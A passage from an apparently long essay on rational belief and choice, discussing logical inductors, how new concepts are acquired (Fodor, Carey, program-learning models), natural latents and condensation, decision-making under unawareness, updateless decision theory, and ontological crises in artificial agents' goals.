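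The algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation each day. To test a single list of prices, it checks the firm's profit under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades, or about 10³⁰ combinations for 100 sentences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources could achieve. No one can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one conjecture, either. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use and compare its role to that of Solomonoff's theory. They suggest testing whether a version with simple traders and a narrow subject could work in practice.

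The agent can assign probabilities only to sentences in its language, which its designer must choose in advance. Some of the language's basic sentences could describe non-mathematical facts, such as the pixels of a camera image, and the agent would then learn about the camera and arithmetic together. The language may also contain symbols that have no meaning yet. If no axiom mentions the symbol "∈", the agent still assigns nonzero probability in the limit to "∈" obeying all the standard axioms of set theory, provided that they are consistent. The agent can therefore learn to use the symbol as a set theorist would, but only if the designer included it in the language and the agent is later told which axioms it obeys.

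## Whether an agent can rationally acquire new concepts

A logical inductor can use only the symbols its designer gave it, but people seem to acquire new concepts. Nobody in Cromwell's day had the concept of a bacterium, and two centuries later physicians were arguing about which diseases bacteria cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, so someone who lacks a concept cannot consider a hypothesis that contains it. But in *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody learns a truly new concept.

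### Fodor's argument

Suppose an experimenter calls some cards "daxes", and these turn out to be the cards that are red or round. Fodor's argument runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them on examples. The learner might try "daxes are the red cards", see a round blue dax, and switch to "daxes are the cards that are red or round".
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
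3. The correct hypothesis states exactly when the new concept applies, so anyone who can state it can already express the concept.
4. So nobody can learn a concept that she couldn't express before.

The learner has gained only the word "dax". Fodor also thought that most everyday concepts, unlike this one, are not combinations of simpler ones. If so, we must be born with them. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives "carburetor" and "grandmother" as examples of concepts that would then be innate.

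Few people accept this conclusion, but it is hard to say which step of the argument is wrong. It is a particular problem for Bayesians, because conditioning tests hypotheses that the agent must already have.

### How children learn to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first step. Carey (2004) notes that one argument against radical conceptual change in childhood is that no known way of learning could produce it. She proposes *bootstrapping* as such a way of learning, and her main example is how children acquire the concepts of the positive integers.

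Infants have two relevant systems. One keeps track of individual objects exactly, but only up to three or four of them. The other estimates the size of larger collections roughly. Neither can represent exactly seven. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, turn Carey's account of what happens next into a computational model:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four, five" as a list of sounds. She knows which word comes next but not what the words mean. Carey calls such a list a *placeholder structure*.
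2. She learns the meanings of "one", "two" and "three", in that order, by matching each word to a small set of objects.
3. She notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one object.
4. At about three and a half, she extends this pattern to the whole list, so that "seven" means one more than "six".

The finished concept covers quantities that neither original system could represent exactly. Carey concludes that learning has increased what the child can express.

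Fodor replied that the last step is itself a hypothesis, roughly "each word means one more than the word before", and that a child who can frame it already has what she needs to express the numbers. The philosopher Georges Rey added two objections, to which Carey (2014) replied. The first is that Carey confuses having a concept with showing it, since a child who suddenly starts to count correctly may have had the concept all along. The second appeals to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", that any evidence fits countless generalisations. What the child knows about "one", "two" and "three" fits the ordinary meanings, but it also fits a system in which the meanings start again from one object after "nine", so something else has to make her prefer the ordinary meanings.

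Carey answers that learners can acquire new *primitives*, symbols they don't assemble from earlier ones, and that how they acquire them also explains why they generalise as they do. "Seven" is a plausible case, since learners first know it only as a place in a list. But to make the leap in the last step, they still need some general ability to apply a rule to its own results. If having that ability counts as already having the concept of number, Fodor is right; otherwise Carey is.

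### What a language can express and what an agent has built

Perfors thinks that Fodor's conclusion is "true but trivial". She distinguishes the *latent* hypothesis space, which contains every hypothesis the agent's system of representation could express, from the *explicit* space, which contains those the agent has constructed and can therefore test and compare. Her analogy is an English typewriter with unlimited paper. *The Tempest* is in the typewriter's latent space from the start, but nobody can read or edit the play until someone types it. A poem in Russian is outside the latent space.

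In her view, learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one and then tests them, but never enlarges the latent space. Any explanation of how an agent adds a hypothesis to the latent space would describe a process, and everything that process could produce would form a larger latent space. The only exception would be a hypothesis that appeared at random, which would hardly count as learning. The concept "carburetor" is then innate only in the sense that every possible program is already in a new laptop.

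This works well against the claim that babies have the concept of a carburetor in any interesting way, but it settles less about Bayesian agents. The process that enlarges what a child can express includes the people who teach her to count, and its "latent space" covers everything any teacher could bring her to think. She has no probabilities over a space like that. For an agent that conditions, the important distinction is between hypotheses its prior covers, including any it has not yet constructed, and those it does not cover.

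Perfors also points out that latent spaces form a hierarchy. A typewriter's keys determine which documents it can produce, but an English typewriter is one of many possible document-producing machines, including Cyrillic typewriters. Henderson, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Woodward (2010) apply this idea to science in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*. In their *hierarchical Bayesian models*, a high-level theory assigns probabilities to more specific theories, which assign probabilities to observations. Evidence bears on the high-level theory through the specific ones, and the high-level theory then guides the search for more of them, somewhat as Kuhn thought paradigms do.

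The food inspector can reason this way about kitchens in general. According to one high-level theory, "rates vary", every infection rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely in a new kitchen. According to another, "all or nothing", half of all kitchens infect every dish and half infect none. She tests five dishes in each of ten kitchens, and in every kitchen either all five are infected or none are. Each kitchen's result has a probability of 1/6 under "rates vary" and 1/2 under "all or nothing", so the ten results multiply the odds in favour of "all or nothing" by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If she started at 1,000 to 1 against "all or nothing", she is now at about 59 to 1 in favour.

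When the first dish in an eleventh kitchen turns out to be infected, she gives the next dish a 99% chance of infection. Under "rates vary" alone, it would be 67%. She formed explicit hypotheses about this kitchen only when she walked in, but her high-level theories had already determined their priors. This partly solves the problem of new theories, since the agent doesn't have to invent a prior for each one. Developmental psychologists use the same kind of model for much larger changes. Perfors et al. (2011) discuss learners who infer that language has a hierarchical phrase structure, or who construct a theory of other people's minds. The learner still needs a top level, and ordinary conditioning cannot add new hypotheses to it.

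### A program for counting

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a Bayesian model of how children learn number words. Each hypothesis is a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. The primitives include tests for whether a set has one, two or three members, operations for combining sets and removing members, basic logic, an operation that returns the next word in the memorised list of number words, and recursion, which lets a program call itself. The data are number words paired with sets. The words occur about as often as they do in speech to children, so most examples involve small numbers. The prior favours short programs and penalises recursion.

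Two of the programs matter most. The *three-knower* program returns "one", "two" or "three" for sets of those sizes and returns no word for larger ones. The counting program returns "one" for a single object. For any other set, it removes an object, finds the word for the remaining set, and returns the next word in the list.

A simplified calculation shows how the model moves from the three-knower program to the counting program. Suppose the prior favours the three-knower program by a million to one, and only sets of four or more objects distinguish the two. For such a set, the counting program gives the word the child hears a probability of 0.8, while the three-knower program picks at random among ten words and so gives it 0.1. Each such example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the counting program by eight.

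| Larger sets heard named | Probability of the counting program |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 6 | 21% |
| 7 | 68% |
| 8 | 94% |

The evidence accumulates steadily, but the child's behaviour would change quite suddenly, as real children's behaviour does. The model also partly answers Rey's question about Goodman. The latent space includes a program in which the meanings start again after "nine", but that program is longer than the counting program, so it has a lower prior and needs specific evidence to overcome it.

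Piantadosi and colleagues say their model makes bootstrapping "computationally and philosophically well-founded". The model explains how a learner can reach a new system of meanings by conditioning alone, but it doesn't refute Fodor, because recursion and "next word" were in the language from the start and the learner only had to combine them.

Das and colleagues make this criticism and report two empirical problems. In the 2012 model, the penalty on recursion determines when a child starts to count, so a smaller penalty could make children skip the three-knower stage. No known group of children skips it. The model also implies that more practice with the numbers one to three shouldn't help a child who already knows those words, but an experiment found that it speeds up the leap to counting.

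In their own model, the three-knower stage matters because two steps along the count list match two additions of an object, and a learner can store this pattern once instead of memorising three separate meanings. The system for small sets stops at about four, so the learner can extend the pattern only by inventing a new *type*, a kind of quantity that consists of expressions such as "four plus one". In the model, a representation is better if it solves the child's tasks accurately and takes little effort to remember and use. The model can also explain why children who speak Slovenian, which has a grammatical form for pairs, learn "two" early, and why a child who can hand over seven objects may be unable to say whether six or nine is more.

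This is closer to what Carey described, but it still relies on built-in material, only in a different place. The learner chooses among 75 languages that the researchers listed in advance. Das and colleagues also assume an unlimited general ability to define new types, which is hard to use until something in the culture, such as a count list, suggests how. Perfors would call everything that this ability can produce the latent space. The model's main contribution is to explain why some parts of that space are much easier to reach from where the child already is.

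### Giving names to useful pieces

An agent searching a large latent space can make its later searches shorter by naming the pieces that prove useful. *DreamCoder* (2020), by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, is the best-known algorithm that does this. It repeats three phases:

1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, and a neural network suggests which pieces to try.
2. In one "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that recur in the programs it has found and adds them to its language as new primitives.
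3. In another sleep phase, it makes up programs in the enlarged language and trains the network on them, so that the network makes better suggestions next time.

If a language has 20 operations and the solution to a task uses ten of them in a row, there are about ten trillion possible sequences. If the algorithm has added five useful combinations to the language and the solution now needs only four pieces, there are about 390,000 possible sequences. Ellis and colleagues applied the method to eight areas, including editing lists, drawing pictures and recovering equations from physics.

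In 2023 Bowers and colleagues published Stitch, which finds reusable pieces of code thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's method. In 2024 Grand and colleagues combined Stitch with a large language model in a system called LILO. The language model helps write the programs and gives the new pieces readable names and descriptions. None of these systems can compute anything that was impossible in the original language, because a name can always be replaced with its definition.

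### What probability theory can license

People use the phrase "new concept" for at least three changes. An agent may adopt a shorter name for something it could already express, construct a hypothesis that its language always allowed, or become able to express something it could not express before. Probability theory treats these changes very differently.

Naming an operation can change an agent's beliefs. Suppose that an operation takes 30 bits to write out and 6 bits once it has a name, and that a program's prior probability halves with each bit of length. Naming the operation makes any program that uses it once about 17 million times more probable, although the agent has observed nothing new. This is rational if the agent treats its choice of language as a high-level hypothesis. The definition takes 30 bits once, so two uses take 42 bits in total with the name and 60 without it. The programs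 that solved past tasks are therefore evidence that the operation is common in the agent's world, and the agent can condition on that evidence. An algorithm that keeps a single best language, as DreamCoder does, only approximates this reasoning.

When an agent constructs a hypothesis that was latent all along, the hypothesis already has a weight in the agent's prior, so the agent only has to multiply that weight by the likelihood of all the evidence so far. Using this weight also guards against hypotheses tailored to the data. If 100 of 1,000 dishes are infected, the hypothesis that exactly those 100 had to be infected fits the data 469 bits better than a 10% infection rate does. But specifying which 100 dishes they are takes about 464 bits, so the hypothesis's low prior cancels nearly all of that advantage.

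Here the agent not only conditions on an observation but also works out something its prior already implied. Until it has done so, the hypotheses it has not constructed are like a catch-all with a known prior and an unknown likelihood. Knowing the prior solves half of the problem with "none of the above", but the agent still can't say how likely the evidence is if one of those hypotheses is true.

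Rational concept acquisition is hard to explain when the new concept adds expressive power to the agent's language. Fodor's argument may fail for children, but it is correct about conditioning, which can't give probability to a sentence outside the agent's language. Romeyn, who later developed open-minded Bayesianism with Wenmackers (as Romeijn), points out that changing the set of statistical hypotheses amounts to changing the language in which an agent makes predictions. Critics had objected that Bayesian theory can handle only a fixed language, while the language of science keeps changing.

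In *Bayesianism and Language Change*, Williamson (2003) tries to answer this objection with formal tools for moving probabilities from one language to another. His practical method covers finite propositional languages, whose sentences are built from finitely many basic ones using "and", "or" and "not".

The laws of probability place some limits on how an agent can add a concept. Suppose an inspector's language has ten basic sentences about a kitchen, which describe 1,024 possible states, and she adds "the kitchen has a toxin". If she keeps her old probabilities, she still has to decide how probable a toxin is in each state, and any numbers from 0 to 1 will satisfy the laws. Williamson's method, or a rule that preserves old ratios, adds a principle that the laws don't supply. It might be a good principle, but the agent needs some reason to adopt it.

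An agent can therefore use probability theory to justify adding new names and newly constructed hypotheses. When a new concept lets her express something she couldn't express before, she can use the theory to check that her new probabilities are consistent and to condition once she has them, but not to determine whether the concept was worth adopting or what its first probabilities should be.

### When two agents' concepts must match

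Even if no rule determines which concepts an agent should adopt, the world may limit its choice. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure its concepts will translate into those of any other agent that predicts equally well. They represent a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity, such as the temperature of a gas, that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

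Alice and Bob both observe two things, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable A and Bob with a latent variable B. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given A in Alice's model, and independent given B in Bob's. Each latent variable thus explains everything that connects the two observations.

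Under these assumptions, A is guaranteed to be a function of B, whichever B Bob uses, if and only if

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Each observation must be enough on its own to determine Alice's variable. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *redundancy*, and they call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So each value of B determines a single value of A. Conversely, Bob may take X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If A is a function of every permissible B, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

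If every kitchen infects either all its dishes or none, "contaminated" is a natural latent for Monday's and Tuesday's results. Even if Bob thinks instead about refrigerator temperatures and strains of bacteria, his variables determine whether the kitchen is contaminated, as long as they explain the whole connection between the two days' results.

### Testing the assumptions

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem needs to allow for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. If the mediation error is at most ε and each observation leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about A, then B leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about A.

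In their example, someone tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in the first batch. At the start, all possible biases of the coin are equally likely. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so knowing the bias must leave at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority on average.

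The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it fails mediation. Two batches with a majority of heads still tend to have similar numbers of heads. The bias itself passes mediation but fails redundancy, since no finite number of tosses reveals it exactly. A natural compromise is to divide the possible biases into bands, but narrowing the bands to improve mediation worsens redundancy. In a rough calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. With ten equal bands, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the right band, but knowing the band leaves about one bit of the shared information unexplained. With 100 bands, the unexplained part almost disappears, but the uncertainty about the band rises to 2.3 bits.

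More tosses don't solve this problem. They make narrower bands readable, but the batches then share finer information as well, so the best achievable total error stays about the same. That error does become small compared with the total shared information, which grows slowly. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, and the qualifier "approximate" matters a lot for continuous quantities like this. They once thought they had proved that whenever a looser, probabilistic kind of natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, even with approximation errors. Their post on *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, and the question remains open.

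The agreement assumption also limits how far the theorem applies to scientific change. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use natural latents to identify which of their concepts will survive into future theories. That may work where the old theory's predictions were right. But scientists often adopt a new concept because it changes their predictions, as relativity did for Mercury's orbit, and the theorem does not apply to observations on which the theories disagree. The theorem also guarantees only that a function from Bob's variables to Alice's exists, so Bob may have no word for her concept and no practical way to compute it.

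Other assumptions also make it possible to identify hidden concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that a learner who compares sufficiently diverse classes of observations can identify the concepts behind them without assuming a particular form for those concepts.

### Sorting information into concepts

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) allows for many concepts at once. Abram Demski explains it in his review *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks some questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. If two subjects both use differential equations, that material should go in a separate notebook, so that a clerk doesn't fetch it twice for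 a visitor who asks about both.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) works through a small example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. We can store each word separately, which takes two bits per word, or store the topic once and add one bit for each word.

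| Question | Bits read, words stored whole | Bits read, topic stored separately | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Storing the topic separately lets an agent answer every question by reading as little stored information as possible, which Eisenstat calls a *perfect* condensation. He proved that if two agents organise the same variables nearly this well, their concepts must approximately correspond.

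Demski notes that the latent variables may belong to a larger space of possibilities than the variables they explain. A new concept therefore need not be definable in terms of old ones, which bears directly on Fodor's argument. Such a concept would increase the agent's expressive power, and the agent would have a reason to adopt it because it would organise what the agent already knows.

But the theorems guarantee agreement most strongly for the concepts that are least new. In a perfect condensation, a concept can be recovered from any one of the variables it helps to explain. For example, either "cat" or "dog" is enough to show that the topic is animals. If the variables take finitely many values, an agent could therefore define the concept by a table in its old vocabulary. The same is true of an exact natural latent, which is a function of X₁. A concept goes beyond the old vocabulary only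 if the old variables don't fully determine it, and for such concepts the theorems give only approximate agreement, or none.

It is still unclear how much agreement remains in less perfect cases. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes conditions under which two agents' concepts should match one to one. Roughly, there must not be too many latent variables, a large enough sample of the relevant observations must reveal each of them, and the sets of observations they explain must differ enough. Without that last condition, each of one agent's concepts still depends on only a few of the other's. He admits that his main example, which uses sums of rolls of biased dice as observations, is somewhat artificial. The conditions are harder to meet for pictures. An observer needs to see enough of a tree to identify it, but a branch of the tree explains some of the same points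 in the picture, so the sets of points that the two concepts explain may not differ enough.

Demski adds that near-perfect condensation is sometimes impossible and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. Both agents must also begin with the same variables to explain. In the desk example, they must already agree on which questions visitors may ask. The theory doesn't explain how an agent comes to ask a new one.

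Kirchner has made the first attempts to apply the scoring rule to language models. In artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, a standard method for extracting features from a neural network achieved 86% of the best possible improvement in the score. In another test, the hidden concept was a choice among 50 words, and a simpler method that finds the main directions of variation did better, because the first method split the choice into many yes-or-no features. Eisenstat's theorem predicts that two well-scoring sets of features will agree with each other. Kirchner did not test this, but he suggests training two feature extractors from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.

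## Choosing under possibilities one cannot describe

An agent calculates the expected utility of an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An agent with a catch-all hypothesis may be able to give that hypothesis a probability, but the agent also needs a utility for outcomes it can't describe. Economists who studied this problem first had to find a way to represent someone who hasn't thought of a possibility.

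### Why an ordinary list of states is not enough

Economists usually model uncertainty with a *state space*, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. An *event* is a set of states, and in the usual models an agent knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) prove that these models can't represent someone who is aware of some possibilities but not others.

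One of their examples is a person having a house built, who doesn't foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway she wants. They make three assumptions about anyone who is unaware of an event E:

- She doesn't know that E is true, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The homeowner may think "I have probably missed something", but she can't think "I have missed the regulations about driveways". The usual models also assume that an agent knows whatever is true in every state, such as "it will rain or it won't". These assumptions conflict:

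1. Suppose that in some state the homeowner is unaware of the regulations.
2. By the third assumption, she is unaware of being unaware of them.
3. By the first assumption, applied to her own unawareness, she doesn't know that she doesn't know about it.
4. By the second assumption, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state. She must therefore know it, which contradicts step 3.

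So the agent can't be unaware of anything. Weakening the assumption about truths that hold in every state doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if anyone who is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as that the claim implies itself, then someone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

The trouble comes partly from identifying each claim with the set of states in which it is true. "If the regulations forbid the driveway, they forbid it" and "if it rains, it rains" are both true in every state, so they count as one claim in the model, although the homeowner may have considered only the second. The same states also serve as both the economist's and the homeowner's descriptions of the world. Dekel and colleagues suggest giving the agent separate, subjective states, in which a claim she hasn't thought of is neither true nor false.

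Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid the result by using several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. The homeowner can then reason in a space that leaves out the regulations. *Unawareness of Theorems* applies the same approach to people who make numerical mistakes because they don't know a theorem. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps a single space and revises the assumption about truths that hold in every state, because an unaware agent violates it. Some philosophers argue that the result applies to only one notion of awareness, and that ordinary state spaces can represent others.

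But a model can represent the homeowner's unawareness without giving her a reason to be careful. If it simply leaves the regulations out of what she considers, she will plan as if her list were complete. She needs to suspect that something is missing, and the three assumptions allow this as long as she can't say what it is.

### An outcome called "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome x to the agent's list, which stands for anything not already on it. Their example is a patient choosing between two drugs. Each drug may succeed, fail or lead to x, and only four of the nine resulting states are free of x and so fully describable. Under their axioms, the agent ranks acts by

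Σ π(s) × u(f(s)) + Σ π(s) × u\*(f(s))

The first sum covers the fully describable states, and the second covers the rest. π(s) is the probability of state s, and f(s) is the outcome of act f in that state. The functions u and u\* assign the same values to familiar outcomes, so the only new number is u\*(x), the "utility of the unknown". A low u\*(x) represents fear of the unknown, and a high one represents excitement about it.

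Suppose the old drug works 60% of the time, fails 40% of the time and has been used for so long that the patient expects no surprises. The new drug works 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time and has an unforeseen effect 10% of the time. If success has utility 1, failure has utility 0 and the unforeseen effect has utility u\*(x), the old drug has an expected utility of 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1 × u\*(x). She should take the new drug if u\*(x) is above −1.

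An observer could detect her suspicion from her choices. She might rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one succeeding, and still take the old drug. If she thought success and failure were the only possibilities, these choices would make no sense.

Karni and Vierø allow an act to yield x, the undescribed effect, only in states where something new has turned up. The patient can be promised "whatever new effect appears, if one does", but nobody could deliver an undescribed effect in a state where both drugs simply work. With this restriction, people could settle every bet in the theory.

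When she discovers a new effect, the probabilities of the old, fully describable states keep their ratios, as in Reverse Bayesianism. Her probability for further surprises can fall or rise. It can fall as it might have for explorers, who had less of the Earth left to discover after mapping a new region, or rise as it might have after the discovery of DNA's structure, which raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the theory to choices over time.

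An observer can use the theory to infer u\*(x) from an agent's choices, but the theory doesn't specify what u\*(x) should be, so it can't help a patient decide how much to fear the new drug. The same number also has to cover both a harmless rash and a fatal reaction if she has thought of neither. Later work relaxes this requirement by letting an agent have different attitudes to unknowns that it perceives differently.

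### Learning from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, look for evidence that one's list is incomplete. They study games in which each player sees only part of the full game, and prove that a player who reasons only within that part can never believe that she is unaware of something. But she can remember having been surprised. In their definition, experience supports a claim p if

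she believes that p was true at some earlier time, and doesn't believe that p was false at any earlier time.

"There is something I am unaware of" passes this test for anyone who has ever discovered a possibility she had missed. The test is very easy to pass because one such discovery is enough and there are no degrees of support. Grant and Quiggin therefore add a rule that lets a player assume she has thought of everything relevant if the rest of the problem is simple enough, by some measure of complexity, and she has coped with such problems before.

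Players can also learn from each other's oversights. Suppose a buyer knows that a firm may have a valuable business opportunity but hasn't thought of a possible lawsuit, while the owner has thought of the lawsuit but not the opportunity. Both think the agreed price favors them, although one person's gain from the sale would be the other's loss. Each can see that the other has overlooked something and infer that he may have done so too. Grant and Quiggin suggest, as a rule of thumb, not trading if the other side may know something that would make the trade a loss.

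Another of their rules is for someone who funds research. Let V(k) be the apparent value of research project k, compared with a safe development project. She sets a research budget B and funds the best-looking research project if

V(k) ≥ −B

An agent with a budget of $3 million would fund a project that looks $2 million worse than the safe one. Grant and Quiggin prove that this choice pays off on average if unforeseen discoveries are worth at least $3 million on average and projects that look better also tend to bring better surprises.

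The opposite rule, a strong version of the precautionary principle, excludes any act that could have unpleasant surprises when a safe option is available. It improves on the agent's ordinary choice if and only if that choice is really worse, on average, than the safe option. This condition nearly restates the question. Only someone with a fuller view of the possibilities could calculate that average, so the agent has to rely on how well the rule has worked in similar cases.

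### Expecting to become more aware

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson add a column marked "??" to the agent's decision table. This column, which they call a *subjective catch-all*, stands for the possibilities she suspects exist and may later be able to specify, not everything she is unaware of.

Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour the proposal given any of the effects she can list, yet reject it because she thinks the effects she can't list would be bad enough to outweigh them. She is maximising expected utility in the ordinary way, with the catch-all "??" as one of the possibilities.

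Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of the unknown as fear or excitement. Steele and Stefánsson think an agent can also base it on evidence, such as the unexpected damage that earlier technologies did to nature and society. They compare this to choosing between a bicycle and a car while allowing for "some unusual road incident", without imagining the incident in detail. This seems right, but the evidence is mixed, because earlier technologies also brought unexpected benefits. Steele and Stefánsson mention the engineers who linked the first computers in the 1960s, when few people foresaw pocket-sized computers with access to most of human knowledge.

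They also consider what agents should believe now if they expect to become more aware. Their answer is much like the requirement that Pettigrew derived, with present probabilities equal to the average of the expected later ones:

P(A) = Σ P(my later probabilities will be Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(A)

Suppose someone planning a trip to the beach gives "sunny" and "cloudy" a probability of 0.4 each and "some other weather" 0.2. If she is sure that she will give the other weather 0.3 once she has thought of it, she should give it 0.3 now. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up giving it 0.1 or 0.3, she can stay at 0.2. A similar norm would apply to preferences, so someone who predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she is aware of more possibilities should prefer to stay at home now.

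### Releasing a moth

Steele and Stefánsson also describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can pull up the cactus by hand or release a foreign moth that eats it. She can't undo the release.

Suppose she could instead keep the moths in an enclosure for a year and study them. Give eradication of the cactus a utility of 10 and pulling it up by hand a utility of 4, and suppose that a year's delay costs 1. She puts a probability of 0.9 on the moth eating the cactus and doing nothing else of importance, and 0.1 on something that she can't describe, with utility u. Releasing the moth now is worth

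0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × u = 9 + 0.1u

Suppose also that the trial would reveal the undescribed effect if there is one. She would then go back to pulling up the cactus, provided that u is below 4. The trial is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4

| Utility of the undescribed outcome | Release now | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 8.4 |
| −6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| −50 | 4 | 8.4 |
| −100 | −1 | 8.4 |

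She should release the moth now if u is above −6 and run the trial if it is below. If p is the probability of the undescribed outcome, the trial is better whenever

p × (4 − u) > 1

At a probability of 0.01, the outcome would have to be worse than −96 to justify waiting. So she doesn't need exact values for p and u, but only needs to judge whether p(4 − u) is above or below 1. The value of the trial is the same for every u below 4, because she can still change her mind after seeing the result.

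This advantage depends on how informative the trial is. If the trial would reveal the undescribed effect only half the time, waiting would be worthwhile only if u were below −16. Some ecological effects may not appear in an enclosure at all.

The strong precautionary principle would forbid the release whatever the numbers, and so would a worst-case rule if she set no limit on how bad the outcome could be. People did release such a moth in Australia in the 1920s, and it destroyed the cactus. Other foreign species introduced there to control pests turned out badly, so the moth's success is weak evidence against caution.

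### Keeping to a plan made with fewer concepts

If the conservationist committed now to releasing the moth next year, whatever the trial showed, she would suffer the drawbacks of the delay and gain nothing from it. But an agent sometimes benefits from committing in advance, because other people's behaviour depends on what they predict the agent will do.

Suppose a stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $1,000, but only if she predicted that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. After tails, paying only costs you $100, so an agent that conditions on the result before choosing will refuse. The stranger can predict this, so such an agent never receives the $1,000. An *updateless* agent follows the plan it would have chosen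 before seeing the evidence, so it pays.

That plan may have left out some possibilities. It may occur to you only after the coin lands tails that the stranger could be a fraud who collects the $100 but never gives anyone $1,000. A strictly updateless agent pays anyway, because its original prior didn't include that possibility.

Some writers on decision theory have proposed *open-minded updatelessness* as a remedy. When the agent notices a new possibility, it chooses a new prior that includes it, and then follows the plan that would have been best under that prior before the evidence came in. If the new prior gives fraud a probability of f, the plan to pay is worth

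(1 − f) × $450 − f × $50 = $450 − $500f

Paying is still the right choice unless f is above 0.9. Learning that the coin landed tails can't change the plan, though realizing that the offer might be a fraud can.

In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader pointed out that an agent that revised its prior by conditioning would lose some of the benefits of updatelessness and become easy to exploit. For example, a blackmailer may threaten to destroy a $1,000 painting unless its owner pays $100. Threatening her makes sense if he can predict that she will decide after hearing the threat, when paying is cheaper than losing the painting, but not if he can predict that she will stick to a plan of never paying.

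An agent can't give a new possibility positive probability by conditioning, because conditioning would leave it at zero. The agent has to revise its probabilities in some other way, but that doesn't settle whether the other way protects it from exploitation.

Ignoring the blackmailer's threat as evidence probably protects the owner of the painting only in part, because his ideas can still influence her. He might describe a possibility she had never considered, under which planning to pay would have been wise. No rule determines how much prior probability she should give it, so her safety depends on her judgement about new possibilities. Refusing ever to revise her plans would protect her from this, but it would also commit her to plans that rest on obvious oversights. It seems sensible for an agent to bind itself only where it gains from being predictable, and to keep its other choices open.

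### When the goal uses concepts the agent has given up

As its list of possibilities grows, an agent may also replace the concepts it used to state its goals. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it no longer knows which states satisfy its goal.

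De Blanc's method translates the old utility function into the new model. For each new state s, a map φ gives a probability φ(t | s) to each old state t that might correspond to it. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

A second map ψ goes from old states to new ones. The agent chooses both maps so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, it should be able to translate the present state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. For each action x, let Tˣ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and let A contain the probabilities of each observation in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the agent minimises

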